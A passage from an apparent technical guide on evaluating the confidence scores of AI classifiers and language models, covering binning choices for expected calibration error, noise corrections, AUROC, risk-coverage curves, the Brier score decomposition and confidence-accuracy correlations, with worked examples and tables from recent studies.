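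Equal-mass bins usually give a better estimate. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, they had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned metric tested, and the difference was larger when the scores were more tightly clustered. Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and checked whether the ranking of recalibration methods stayed the same. The rankings were more consistent with equal-mass bins but still far from full agreement. Their average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.37 for equal-width bins, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

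Equal-mass bins can become very wide where scores are rare, as Nixon and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers have scores above 0.9 and the other 50 are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9. With ten equal-mass bins, the lowest bin contains all 50 lower-scoring answers and another 50 with scores above 0.9, so it shows almost nothing about accuracy at a score of 0.6. Ten equal-width bins would spread the 50 lower-scoring answers over six bins, with only about eight in each. An evaluator who cares about that range needs to collect more answers there.

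The crowded range often matters more to an operator. A single bin from 0.9 to 1.0 can't help the billing company choose between thresholds of 0.95 and 0.98, but equal-mass bins would divide that range into several parts.

### Confidence scores on round numbers

Both kinds of bins work poorly for language models that state their confidence as a number, because the models use only a few different numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values covered 78 to 92 percent of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of the questions, and was right on 79 percent of those.

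With equal-width bins, the ECE can depend on which bin gets a score that falls on a boundary. Suppose a model gives 400 answers a score of 0.90 and gets 80 percent of them right, and gives another 400 a score of 0.95 and gets all of them right. If the software puts 0.90 in the bin below, the two groups are separate and the ECE is 0.075. If it puts 0.90 in the bin above, the groups share a bin, their errors partly cancel, and the ECE is 0.025. Papers rarely mention this choice.

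Equal-mass bins cannot always keep tied scores together. If 400 of 1,000 answers have a score of 0.95, ten bins of 100 answers each must split them. Some software does this in a way that may depend only on the order of the answers in the file. These splits can raise the ECE but cannot lower it. Other software keeps tied answers together, and may then merge neighbouring scores into one bin, where errors can cancel and lower the ECE.

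Published comparisons show changes in both directions. Ibrahim and Zaki switched from 15 equal-width bins to 15 equal-mass bins, and Dai and Wang did the same with ten bins of each kind:

| Model | Comparison by | Equal-width | Equal-mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Ibrahim and Zaki | 0.075 | 0.156 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Ibrahim and Zaki | 0.073 | 0.123 |
| Jev | Ibrahim and Zaki | 0.157 | 0.154 |
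| GPT-5.2 | Dai and Wang | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Dai and Wang | 0.115 | 0.078 |

Jev's scores vary almost continuously, and its ECE hardly changed. The other four models' stated confidences were round numbers, and their ECEs changed by 0.03 to 0.08. Sonnet 5's ECE went from less than half of Jev's to slightly above it, although Ibrahim and Zaki describe the order of their models as stable.

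A simple remedy is to give every distinct score its own bin. There are then no bin boundaries to choose, and overconfidence at one score can't cancel underconfidence at another within the same bin. Accuracy estimates for scores that a model uses only a few times will still be noisy, but those scores have little weight in the average.

### Estimators that correct for noise

Since the expected amount of noise in a bin is predictable, an analyst can subtract it. Meteorologists developed an estimator that does this for the squared error, and Kumar and colleagues brought it to machine learning. It replaces each bin's squared gap with

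$$\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(b)\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)}{n_b - 1}$$

and then takes the weighted average over the bins as usual. The second term estimates how large the squared gap would be from chance alone.

The worked example in the previous section had 1,000 answers in five bins and a root-mean-square error of 0.052. In its bottom bin, 100 answers had a mean confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.65. The squared gap is 0.0100, and subtracting the correction of 0.0023 leaves 0.0077. In the middle bin, confidence and accuracy were both 0.75, so the corrected value is negative. After correcting all five bins and taking the square root of the average, the error is 0.043, which suggests that noise accounted for nearly a fifth of the original figure.

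For a well-calibrated system, the corrected average can be below zero. A negative result means that the measured error was no larger than chance would produce.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the corrected estimator also needs less data. To estimate the squared error to within half of its true value, the ordinary method needs samples roughly in proportion to the number of bins, while the corrected method needs them roughly in proportion to the square root of that number. The correction only deals with noise, however, so gaps that cancel inside a bin stay hidden. It also applies to squared gaps, not the absolute gaps in ECE. Kumar and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for ECE that worked well in their experiments, but did not prove a guarantee for it.

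Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different method, the monotonic sweep, which uses the data to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and increases the number by one until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the last number without a fall. The method assumes that true accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises, so it treats any fall as noise. The worked example has such a fall, from 0.65 in the bottom bin to 0.60 in the next. With 100 answers in each bin, a difference that small could easily be chance.

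In simulations based on the ten image classifiers, the sweep's average absolute bias was about 30 percent smaller than the corrected estimator's. For perfectly calibrated models, the corrected estimator was better because the sweep tended to use too many bins. Both were consistently better than ordinary binned error with equal-width bins.

The choice of estimator affected which recalibration method looked best. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used the usual 15-bin estimate to choose between histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores. The reference choice was the method with the lowest error when they calculated it from curves fitted to the data. Choosing by the usual estimate matched the reference for 3 of the 10 models, about as many as choosing at random would, while choosing by the sweep matched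 it for 7. Ten models is a small sample, and the reference curves assume that accuracy rises with confidence, which may favour the sweep.

That assumption is less secure for language models' stated confidence. Roelofs and colleagues justify it with an argument about models trained to maximise the likelihood of the correct labels, but the number a chatbot writes after its answer doesn't come from that kind of training. If a model writes "100" out of habit, its accuracy at 100 could in fact be lower than its accuracy at 95. The sweep would merge those bins as if the drop were noise, which could hide the most dangerous errors.

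### How many bins to use

More bins reduce cancellation and increase noise, so the best number depends on the size of the test. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, worked out the trade-off for ECE. For $B$ equal-width bins and $N$ answers, they proved that the average difference between binned ECE and true ECE is at most

$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{N}},$$

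where $L$ is the steepest rate at which accuracy changes with confidence. The first term is the most that cancellation can contribute, and it falls as bins are added. The second term is the limit on noise, and it rises. The total is smallest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers, and the bound then shrinks at the same slow rate. Halving it takes eight times as much data.

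The bound is a worst case and is too loose to use as a margin of error. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 answers, it is smallest at about 23 bins, where it still allows an average difference of 0.27. Futami and Fujisawa set the number of bins in their experiments to the cube root of the sample size, which would be 10 bins for 1,000 answers. They also show that binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower limit on true ECE, even on average, so an evaluator can't treat binned ECE as a cautious estimate in either direction.

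Their result requires scores that vary continuously and an accuracy that changes smoothly with confidence. Stated confidences that fall on a few round numbers don't vary continuously. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator of the squared error is guaranteed to approach the true value without some assumption.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-mass bins and sets their number with Sturges' rule, an old histogram formula that takes the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, adds one and rounds up. For 1,000 questions, this gives 11 bins.

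An analyst who only wants to detect miscalibration, not measure its size, may be able to use far more bins. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives a formula for the largest number of bins that still lets a test detect an error of a given size. The formula is for models that assign probabilities to a whole range of outcomes, such as tomorrow's possible temperatures, so it does not carry over directly to confidence in an answer. In Kipnis's example, with 5,000 test cases, the limit is 303 bins. The limit grows with the square of the number of cases, so 1,000 cases would allow only 12. The error in this example changes direction so often that 12 bins would average nearly all of it away, and the smaller test would miss it.

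### When the bins change the conclusion

If calibration is poor, the choice of bins often makes little difference. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured Llama 3's calibration on multiple-choice questions in many languages. The model's average ECE outside English stayed between 22.8 and 23.3 percent with 10, 15, 20 or 25 bins. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares a small labelling model's published scores with versions recalibrated by temperature scaling and isotonic regression. The ECE of the published scores ranged from 0.133 with 5 bins to 0.156 with 20. Under all five binning rules, temperature scaling was best, isotonic regression second and the published scores worst.

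Close comparisons are less robust. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares stated confidence with the output of an internal probe on the same 842 questions:

| Signal | ECE with 15 bins | ECE with 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.034 |

With 15 bins, stated confidence looks clearly better calibrated, but with 10 bins the two signals are almost equal. Because the models got 28 percent of these questions right, even a perfectly calibrated signal would have an expected ECE of up to about 0.048 with 15 bins and 0.039 with 10, depending on how evenly the answers filled the bins. Most or all of the measured error could therefore be noise, and the test is too small to show which signal is better calibrated.

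Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods for a CIFAR-10 classifier using 32 versions of the calibration metric. Temperature scaling ranked first on standard ECE but fifth when they replaced the equal-width bins with equal-mass bins and changed nothing else.

### What to report with an ECE

An ECE of 0.04 could describe a system with a real fault or a perfectly calibrated system with a small test. To make the figure comparable with another, a report needs to state:

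- the formula, including whether the gaps are absolute or squared and whether it covers only the top answer or every class;
- the number of bins, whether they have equal width or equal mass, and what happens to ties and to scores on a boundary;
- the number of answers in the test and in each bin;
- any correction for noise;
- whether the figure pools all the answers or averages separate results for each task;
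- how many answers the analyst left out, and why.

Omitted answers can be a large share of the test. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number instead of a confidence on 55 percent of the items. The researchers left those items out of the calibration results, so the model's ECE describes less than half of its answers.

It also helps to report the ECE a perfectly calibrated system would show on the same test. The analyst keeps the confidence scores and replaces the real outcomes with random ones, so that an answer with a score of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of counting as correct. The analyst then computes the ECE with the same bins and repeats the process a thousand times, drawing new random outcomes each time, to find the range that chance alone would produce. If the measured ECE is inside that range, the test has not shown that the system is miscalibrated, although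 a larger test might.

Two ECEs are easiest to compare when they come from the same questions and the same code. If the tests differ in size, the analyst can draw a random subset of the larger one to match the smaller, so that noise inflates both figures by similar amounts. Publishing the score and outcome for every answer is best. For a test of 1,000 questions, this takes only two columns of numbers, and it lets anyone recompute the result with other bins or with one of the bin-free measures described in a later section.

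## Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

ECE doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Model B gives 50 answers a confidence of 1.0, and all 50 are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 are right. Both models have an ECE of 0 because their accuracy equals their confidence at every score, but only Model B's scores help separate right answers from wrong ones.

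With a confidence threshold of 0.9, Model A never acts alone, so staff have to review all 100 answers. Model B acts on 50 answers and makes no mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 wouldn't make Model A more useful, since it would then act on all 100 answers and get 20 wrong.

Two other metrics do show the difference. AUROC is 0.5 for Model A and about 0.81 for Model B, where higher is better. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 for Model A and 0.12 for Model B. It is the average squared difference between each confidence score and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

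### How AUROC works

If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Model B's 20 wrong answers all score 0.6. Of its 80 right answers, 50 score 1.0, which is higher than every wrong answer, and the other 30 score 0.6 and tie with every wrong answer. Its AUROC is therefore 50/80 + ½ × 30/80, or 0.8125. For Model A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the average for random scores. An AUROC below 0.5 means that confidence tends to be higher on wrong answers.

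AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw this curve, the analyst lowers the confidence threshold step by step and plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of Model B's scores would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC at 0.8125. Increasing the number of wrong answers at 0.6 from 20 to 40 would also leave it unchanged, because AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy. Some papers instead report a correlation coefficient between confidence and correctness, which the next section covers.

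### Risk-coverage curves

An operator usually wants to know how many answers the system can handle alone and how many of those will be wrong. Coverage is the share of answers at or above the threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve shows both at every possible threshold. The analyst draws it in four steps:

1. Sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest.
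2. Accept only the first answer, then the first two, and so on to the end of the list.
3. At each step, calculate coverage and selective risk for the accepted answers.
4. Plot selective risk against coverage.

Here are the calculations for a test with five answers:

| Score | Outcome | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0 of 2 | 0 |
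| 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 100% | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, about 0.20, and lower is better. Some papers instead plot accuracy against the share of answers the system rejects. That plot gives the same information, but a larger area is better.

AURC penalises confident errors heavily, because a wrong answer near the top of the list counts in almost every step. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for the weight of each error. In a test of 100 answers, an error on the most confident answer adds about 500 times as much to AURC as an error on the least confident one.

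Answers with the same score have no order, so the analyst has to average over the possible orders. Model A's selective risk is then 0.20 at any coverage, which makes its AURC 0.20. Model B's risk is 0 up to 50 percent coverage and then rises to 0.20, for an AURC of about 0.06. But an operator can't use most of the points on these averaged curves, because a threshold can't separate tied answers. With Model B, the only possible coverages are 0, 50 and 100 percent.

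Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on accuracy, because even a perfect ranking eventually includes the wrong answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares each classifier with an ideal curve on which every right answer comes first. For a model with 80 percent accuracy, the area under that curve is about 0.02. Subtracting this from each model's AURC gives an excess AURC of about 0.18 for Model A and 0.04 for Model B.

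When two models are compared by AURC, higher accuracy can outweigh poorer ranking of right and wrong answers. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested LLaDA 8B on 400 school mathematics problems with some letters swapped. LLaDA 8B is a language model that fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. A version they had retrained to cope with typing errors got 40.5 percent right and had an AUROC of 0.637. The original got 37.2 percent right, and a probe of its hidden states ranked its answers with an AUROC of 0.665. The retrained version still had the better AURC, 0.478 against 0.524, because it made fewer mistakes.

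### When an average hides the threshold in use

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no operator would choose. Suppose Model C also gets 80 of 100 answers right. It gives 75 answers a score of about 0.93, and 70 of them are right. It gives the other 25 a score of 0.4, and 10 of them are right. Model C is perfectly calibrated and has the same AUROC as Model B.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
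|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AURC | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Answers at or above 0.9 | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Wrong among them | none | 0 | 5 |

Model B has the better AURC and Model C has the better Brier score, so which model ranks first depends on the summary metric. At a threshold of 0.9, Model C saves staff 25 more reviews than Model B but lets through five wrong answers. It is the better choice only if letting through one wrong answer is less harmful than doing five extra reviews, and none of the summary metrics accounts for that trade-off.

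*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes AUROC as independent of any specific operating point. This suits researchers who don't know how someone will use the scores, but an operator with a threshold in mind needs the coverage and selective risk at that threshold. AURC has the same limitation. Luo and colleagues, who trained models to improve it, acknowledge that a better AURC doesn't guarantee more coverage at a particular level of risk. A later section explains how to put a statistical limit on selective risk.

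### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score for $N$ answers with scores $c_i$ and outcomes $Y_i$ is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - Y_i)^2.$$

It combines calibration and discrimination, and a short derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how. Take a group of answers that all have the score $p$, of which a share $q$ are right. The squared difference is $(1-p)^2$ for each right answer and $p^2$ for each wrong one, so the average for the group is

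$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second remains even if the group is perfectly calibrated, and it is smallest when the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Suppose group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the answers, with score $p_k$ and accuracy $q_k$, and the overall accuracy is $\bar{y}$. Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

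$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$. Resolution, $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2$, measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and it lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, depends only on overall accuracy. Meteorologists developed this decomposition and call calibration error "reliability". According to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026), Sanders first separated reliability from the rest of the score, which later work divided into resolution and uncertainty.

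Models A and B both have a calibration error of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Model A's resolution is 0 because it has only one group. Model B's two groups have accuracies of 1.0 and 0.6, each 0.2 away from the average of 0.8. Its resolution is therefore 0.2² = 0.04, and its Brier score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

The total Brier score doesn't show how much each part contributes. If Model B understated its confidence by 0.2 every time, reporting 0.8 and 0.4, its calibration error would be 0.04 and its Brier score would be 0.16, the same as Model A's. Recalibration would fix this version of Model B but couldn't improve Model A.

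This happens with real scores too. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared eight confidence scores for answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The test had 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage supplied with the question, and the model got about 81 percent right. These are the results for five of the scores, with a constant score for comparison:

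| Confidence score | ECE | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 |
| Separate decision model | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| Same model as judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Constant at overall accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

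The probe has the worst ECE in the table, and its Brier score is no better than the constant's. But it has the highest resolution, and its AUROC of about 0.88 was the best of the eight. It also let the system act on the largest share of answers when Alves and Vermeersch required high accuracy. Removing calibration error would lower the probe's Brier score to about 0.09, but would hardly change the Brier score of stated confidence, which has very little calibration error.

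Stated confidence also took only eight values, and its AUROC was close to 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 on stated confidence accepted almost every answer, and 82 percent of those were right. The same threshold on the probe's score accepted 76 percent of the right answers, and 95 percent of the accepted answers were right. The probe's advantage may not extend to other kinds of question. On the 164 test questions without a passage, its AUROC was 0.62 and that of the model as judge was 0.66, a difference well within the margin of error.

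Brier scores from tests with different accuracies are hard to compare because the score's uncertainty term changes with accuracy. A model that is 95 percent accurate and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475. This is much better than Model B's score, even though the model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores whether right or wrong answers get the higher scores. A system that gave every right answer a score of 0 and every wrong answer a score of 1 would have the highest possible resolution, but an AUROC of 0 and a calibration error of 1.

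The decomposition is also exact only if all the scores in a group are equal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) explains that when the groups are bins, the three terms leave out the differences between scores within a bin. In that study's tests, the combined terms for stated confidence differed from the true Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006. The upper end of that range is about half the resolution of stated confidence in the table above.

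*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) recalibrates the scores with a rising step function fitted to the outcomes, so the analyst doesn't have to choose bins. The resulting drop in the Brier score is the calibration error. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated scores' Brier score is than that of a constant score. The original Brier score exactly equals the constant score's Brier score plus the calibration error minus the discrimination. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses this method but warns that the fit can be optimistic on small samples, and that higher discrimination doesn't prove better decisions at every threshold.

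### The effect of recalibration on ranking

Recalibration usually applies an increasing function to every score. This keeps the answers in the same order from lowest to highest score, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same even if ECE falls a lot.

For System C in the first section, recalibration would change the two scores from 0.99 and 0.92 to 0.90 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would then act on 60 answers instead of all 100. But the operator could have selected the same 60 with the old scores by raising the threshold to 0.95. Recalibration makes the threshold easier to interpret, but it doesn't create any new way to divide the answers.

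When Yadav and colleagues applied temperature scaling to LLaDA's scores on the misspelled problems, ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.133 but AUROC stayed at 0.575. Luo and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold that would give 75 percent accuracy on a set of medical exam questions, using a model whose training had rewarded only correct answers. Only 66.6 percent of the answers with the top score of 1.0 were right, so no threshold could reach the target. Temperature scaling lowered the top score to 0.62, but accuracy at that score was still 66.6 percent.

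Some recalibration methods lose part of the ranking of answers by confidence. Histogram binning, for example, gives all answers in a bin the same confidence, so a threshold can't separate them. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it to decide which answers to accept.

Whether temperature scaling keeps the order depends on what it is applied to. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one makes the classifier more confident, and a higher one makes it less confident. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) note in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* that temperature scaling of a single confidence score is an increasing function, so it keeps the order. For a classifier with many classes, the top class's new probability depends on how all the other classes compare with it. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives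 an example with four classes.

| Image | Probabilities of the four classes | Confidence at temperature 0.3 | At 1 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| Second | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| Third | 0.38, 0.30, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

At a temperature of 1, the classifier is most confident about the first image. Lowering the temperature increases the top class's lead over the other classes. In the second image, the top class is twice as probable as any other, so its probability rises to 0.771. In the first image, another class is close behind at 0.40, so the top probability rises only to 0.594, and the classifier is now more confident about the second image than the first. Raising the temperature to 3 instead swaps the second and third images in the confidence ranking. Temperature can't change the ranking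 when there are only two classes, because the top probability then depends only on the difference between the two outputs.

In practice, the reordering seems to have little effect. When Rabanser and Papernot tested three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered ECE for all three but hardly changed excess AURC. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which can reorder the answers much more, improved excess AURC the most.

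### Tests in which calibration and ranking disagree

A score can have a low ECE because it usually stays close to the system's overall accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues found this in the 842-question test described in the previous section, where the models got 28 percent right. With ten bins, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, about half the 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 after recalibration, so an operator with a threshold above that would have had to review every answer in those nine.

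In a more extreme case, Yadav and colleagues trained a probe to detect typing errors in the question and used its output as a confidence score. Its ECE was 0.012, the lowest of all the methods they tested, but its AUROC was 0.533, only slightly better than chance. Every question in the test had typing errors, so detecting them gave little indication of which answers were wrong. Checking whether one extra sampled answer agreed with the original gave a much worse ECE of 0.394 but a better AUROC of 0.711. With ten extra samples, ECE was 0.117 and AUROC was 0.842, but this required running the model 11 times.

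The choice of metric also matters during training. Luo and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several facts. One copy's reward included a Brier score penalty to encourage calibrated confidence. The other's reward came from AURC, so it was highest for confident right answers and lowest for confident wrong ones.

| Training reward | ECE | AURC | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Accuracy of the most confident 50% |
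|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| AURC | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

On questions chosen so that differences in accuracy wouldn't affect the comparison, the copy with the Brier reward had an average confidence of 0.45 when it was right and 0.39 when it was wrong. The other copy averaged 0.89 and 0.52. It was overconfident, but a threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones much better. After training on mathematics problems instead, the differences were in the same direction but smaller. The copy with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.12 and an AURC of 0.26, and the other had 0.18 and 0.24.

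Luo and colleagues also report that only the copy with the AURC reward met the 75 percent accuracy target on new medical questions. This is weak evidence, because that copy acted on only about 38 of the 1,273 questions and the other copy on about 18.

A change in how researchers extract confidence can make it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones while average ECE barely changes. When Kim and Kang scored the same answers under the prompt that had originally produced them instead of the bare question, the average AUROC of the token scores rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Average ECE went from 0.309 to 0.308, improving for some combinations of model and dataset and worsening for others, while AUROC improved in all 20. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, worse than the token scores from either prompt, but its AUROC of 0.702 was between theirs.

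Sometimes a confidence score that is slightly less well calibrated is much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Cong and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to mark school pupils' short answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated samples gave the lowest ECE, 0.029. A score combining three of the model's confidence signals with the length of the pupil's answer and how consistently people had marked similar answers had an ECE of 0.044, but a better Brier score, 0.138 against 0.186, and the highest AUROC. The model marked 70 percent of all answers correctly, and about 90 percent of those that remained after the 40 percent with the lowest combined scores were sent to a teacher.

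Methods that score poorly on ECE often score poorly on AUROC too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) compares five confidence methods for four activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. With 6,000 samples for each pairing of method and oracle, asking the oracle for a number gave the highest ECE and the lowest AUROC on all four oracles. Making the oracle choose between fixed options gave the highest AUROC on every oracle, but a different method had the lowest worst-case ECE across the four.

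## Confidence-accuracy correlation and how it is misread

Many papers on AI confidence report a correlation coefficient, usually Pearson's r. It is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The term "confidence-accuracy correlation" covers several calculations, and the same set of answers can give an r of 0.2 under one and almost 1 under another.

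| What the researcher correlates | What the result indicates |
|---|---|
| Confidence and correctness, answer by answer | whether a system tends to be more confident when it is right |
| Mean confidence and accuracy, bin by bin | whether accuracy rises steadily with confidence |
| Mean confidence and accuracy, model by model | whether the more confident models are the more accurate ones |
| Mean confidence and accuracy, benchmark by benchmark | whether a model is more confident on the tests it does better on |

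An operator who lets a system act on answers scored 0.9 or higher needs to know how many of those answers are wrong, and none of these four correlations gives that number.

### Correlation over single answers

When one of the two variables is always 1 or 0, as correctness is, statisticians call Pearson's r the point-biserial correlation. It simplifies to

$$r = \frac{\bar c_{\text{right}} - \bar c_{\text{wrong}}}{s_c}\,\sqrt{a(1-a)},$$

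where $\bar c_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average confidence on right and wrong answers, $s_c$ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and $a$ is accuracy. Model B in the previous section got 80 of 100 answers right. Its average confidence was 0.85 when it was right and 0.60 when it was wrong, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, so r is 0.25 / 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.50.

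Two other coefficients use only the order of the scores. Spearman's replaces each value with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma compares every right answer with every wrong one. If the right answer has the higher confidence in $C$ pairs and the lower confidence in $D$ pairs, then

$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

| | Pearson | Spearman | Gamma | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
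| Model A | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Model C | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Model A gave every answer the same score, so all three correlations are undefined because they divide by zero. Models B and C have the same AUROC, but Pearson's r is higher for C and gamma is higher for B. Gamma leaves out ties, so it is a perfect 1 for Model B even though 30 of the model's right answers have the same score as all 20 wrong ones. For the same reason, gamma makes confidence look more informative than it is when language models state it in a few round numbers. If there are no ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

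### Calibrated confidence can have a low correlation

Suppose a system's scores are perfectly calibrated and have a mean of $\mu$. Accuracy is then also $\mu$, and the variance of correctness is $\mu(1-\mu)$. Calibration means that $E[Y \mid c] = c$, so $E[cY] = E[c^2]$, and the covariance of confidence and correctness is $E[c^2] - \mu^2$. This is just the variance of the scores. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

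$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(c)\,\mu(1-\mu)}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

So r depends on how widely the scores are spread, even when every score is exactly right. Here are the results for scores spread evenly over three ranges:

| Range of scores | Accuracy | r | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.58 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
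| 0.8 to 1 | 90% | 0.19 | 0.904 | 0.867 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 97.5% | 0.09 | 0.975 | 0.967 |

The scores in the last row are perfectly calibrated, although their r of 0.09 could be misread as failure. A small test may not detect a correlation this weak. With 100 answers, r would often fall anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2 even if a system's confidence had no relation to correctness.

A common check is to plot the confidence of right and wrong answers separately and see whether the two groups differ. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a well-calibrated model as one that is more confident when correct and less confident when incorrect, and finds no clear distinction between the two groups in its tests. But even a calibrated model can show little difference. If its scores are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the two averages differ by less than 0.04 and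 the groups overlap by about 70 percent. The paper's better evidence of overconfidence is that models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own than to answers presented as the user's.

The formula also gives a reference value for judging a measured r. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each one to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45, and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal of the three. The last column of the next table shows the formula's result for each model's mean and standard deviation.

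| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Measured r | r if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.119 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.143 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.015 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.207 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.273 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.015 | 0.16 |

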